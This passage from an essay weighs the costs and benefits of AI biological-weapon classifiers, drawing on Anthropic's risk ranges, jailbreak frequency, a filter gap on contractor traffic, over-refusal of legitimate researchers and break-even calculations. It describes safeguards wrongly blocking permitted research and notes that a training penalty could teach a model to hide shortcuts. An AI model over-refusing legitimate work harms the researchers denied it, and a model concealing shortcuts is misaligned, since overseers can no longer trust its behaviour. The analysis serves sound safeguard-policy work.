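The probability matters most because it is so uncertain. The probabilities in the table are Anthropic's range for a novel biological weapon, as thezvi reports it, converted to yearly values. At the low end of that range, the safeguard causes six times as much harm as it prevents, while at the high end it prevents about 67 times as much as it causes.

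Anthropic's range needs to be lowered before it goes into the formula, because only part of the risk would come from one company's model. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that AI's share of the blame for an attack would depend on how much it had helped the attackers and what they would have done without it. The harm needs to be raised, because Anthropic expects that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If the harm were $100 trillion and a tenth of the risk came from the model, the two adjustments would cancel out, and the results in the table's first row wouldn't change.

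The February report gave no numerical probability for known biological weapons. It described a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire such a weapon. Those helped by Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. But everyone in the trial made critical errors, so a better score didn't mean a workable plan.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think such assessments may create a false sense of security. They dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If they are right, assessors who rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier underestimate the probability.

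Other experts also give much higher probabilities than the one in the example. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. That is about 2% a year, or 200 times the probability in the example. But the survey was about AI in general, and it counted any financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, a hundredth of the harm in the example. A 2% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion a year, only twice the $1 billion in the example.

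The size of the harm is easier to estimate. The figures Anthropic cited for COVID-19 include a UN forecast of nearly $8.5 trillion in lost output over two years and an International Monetary Fund projection of $28 trillion over six. Both leave out the value of lives lost. Anthropic also cited an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths. Valuing 10 million deaths at $2 million each would add $20 trillion, so $10 trillion is probably too low for an attack as deadly as COVID-19.

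Anthropic has some evidence about the share its classifiers prevent. In 2025 it expected that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it hadn't learned of any such jailbreak in more than six months, although the ones it found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. But there was a gap in the classifiers' coverage of contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi notes that in August Anthropic changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

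The share prevented can be negative, because a safeguard can worsen the risk it targets. For example, a training penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts might teach it to hide them instead.

Errors in estimating the harm the safeguard does can also change the answer, as the last two rows of the table show, but a company can reduce these errors much more easily, for instance by surveying the people it blocks.

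### Objections to the calculation

This calculation already gives a great deal of weight to millions of deaths, though some people would reject it because nothing on the cost side compares with them. If the catastrophe did $1 quadrillion of harm, the safeguard in the example would prevent $50 billion of expected harm a year, and its $150 million cost would hardly matter. A society may also reasonably pay more than the expected harm to avoid a disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. The company can reflect this by multiplying the benefit by some factor. If the safeguard prevented only a tenth of the harm, any factor above 1.5 would make it worthwhile.

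A safeguard can make one catastrophe less likely and another more likely, so treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad doesn't help to work out the net effect. The safeguard in the example reduces the yearly probability of an attack by 0.005 percentage points. If slower vaccine research made an equally harmful natural pandemic more likely by the same amount, the safeguard would save nobody on balance. Someone who cares only about catastrophes therefore still has to count lost research. Anthropic doesn't treat the harm as infinite either. It considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible, and in February it doubted that the benefits of the strictest protection would outweigh its drawbacks.

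The example left out privacy, which has the same effect as pricing it at zero. If the safeguard stores the conversations of 100 million people, a loss of privacy worth $3.50 a year to each of them would cancel the $350 million net benefit. A human rights lawyer might object that nobody can put a price on a right. Prices can also be unfair, since valuing lost time by people's wages makes a professor's hour count for more than a student's. These are good reasons not to let a large total excuse serious harm to a few people. A company can still use the $3.50 figure to see that privacy might determine whether the safeguard does more good than harm, then protect privacy with a fixed limit instead of a price.

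Executives might also use the cost figures as an excuse to weaken safeguards. Blocked requests are easier to count than attacks, so the costs may seem more real than the benefit. An executive who wants a looser classifier could choose a probability from the bottom of Anthropic's 400-fold range. To make this harder, the company could publish its ranges before anyone proposes a change and ask outside reviewers to check both the costs and the benefit. The same figures can also support a stronger safeguard. In the example, raising the share prevented from 50% to 60% would be worth another $100 million a year.

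Harms left out of the assessment can still affect the decision. Anthropic considers the impact on legitimate users when it chooses how to respond to a new jailbreak, but its February report doesn't specify how much weight that impact gets. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether concern for these users has already led the company to choose a weaker response. They could judge that more easily if Anthropic published the estimated harm to legitimate users from each option.

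AI companies have a reason to take over-refusal into account because it loses them customers, but the revenue they lose can be smaller than the harm. Anthropic says it wants to get Fable 5's abilities to as many users as possible, as quickly as possible, and it narrowed the biology block within two months. In the example, each researcher loses $5,000 worth of time a year. If a subscription costs $1,200 a year, the company loses at most $1,200, and nothing if the researcher complains but keeps paying. It also loses nothing when a student on a free plan gives up, or when a patient waits longer for a drug that hasn't been developed yet.

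Anthropic's early exemptions from its classifiers went mostly to large organisations. In February 2026, one major life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions. Only a few hundred other users had one, apart from people with US security clearances who used a separate government product. Large organisations may be easier to vet, so this doesn't prove that revenue decided who got access. But independent researchers can't rely on commercial pressure to get them access. Commercial pressure is also a poor guide to how much protection the public needs, because most of the people an attack might kill aren't customers.

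### Deciding without a single total

A company can set some minimum protections that apply whatever the net benefit. It might require a person to read a conversation before anyone calls the police, and refuse to use a classifier that wrongly blocks any language group more than twice as often as the average user. Suppose the classifier with a net benefit of $350 million breaks the language rule, and a fairer one has a net benefit of $320 million. The company would use the fairer one and could disclose that the rule reduced the net benefit by $30 million. Proportionality would still matter for safeguards that meet the minimum, because a safeguard can satisfy every rule and still cost far more than it is worth.

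Break-even analysis is useful when people can't agree on a probability. Instead of estimating it, the company works out how high it would have to be for the benefit to equal the costs:

break-even probability = (*B* + *R* + *V* + *D*) / (*H* × *s*)

In the example, the break-even probability is $150 million / ($10 trillion × 50%), or 0.003% a year (about 1 in 33,000). Someone who thinks the probability is 0.01% and someone who thinks it is 0.1% can therefore agree to adopt the safeguard. If the safeguard prevents only a tenth of the harm, the break-even probability rises to 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700, and they no longer agree. The company can calculate a break-even value for any other input. For instance, the safeguard in the example has to prevent at least 15% of the expected harm.

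Break-even analysis can't settle the matter if the break-even figure falls well within the range of reasonable estimates. The 0.003% in the example is well within Anthropic's range for novel weapons, which is 0.0005% to 0.2% a year. The analysis still gives experts a more specific question than whether the risk is "low".

If two safeguards are equally strong, the company can ignore the probability and the harm, which are the same for both, and choose the safeguard that costs less. With its August update to Fable 5, Anthropic tried to find a safeguard that was about as strong but cost less. If a similar update removed 85% of the false blocks in the example, their cost would fall from $50 million to $7.5 million. The $100 million of lost research might not fall at all, because the August update still blocked dual-use work.

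The company also has to check that the two safeguards are equally strong. Anthropic says Fable 5's new classifier still "generally" catches dangerous requests, which leaves room for a small loss of protection. In the example, the update saves $42.5 million, but each percentage point of protection is worth $10 million, so the new safeguard would be the worse choice if protection fell by more than 4.25 points. Even if test attacks were a perfect substitute for real ones, the company would need about 2,200 independent attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

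Any of these decisions can go out of date. Suppose open models improve and the share prevented falls steadily from 50% to 10% over a year, while the harm the safeguard does stays the same. The safeguard would start to do more harm than good after about ten and a half months. A company could plan to review the decision after six months, or sooner if an open model matched its own in biology or someone published a universal jailbreak. The review might also lead to a stronger safeguard, for example if the jailbreak worked.

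The company should also decide in advance what happens if it misses the review date, because a safeguard can stay in place for years after it stops being justified, as the frequent blood tests for clozapine did. One option is to keep the safeguard but publicly announce the missed date, so that the people the safeguard blocks can ask why.
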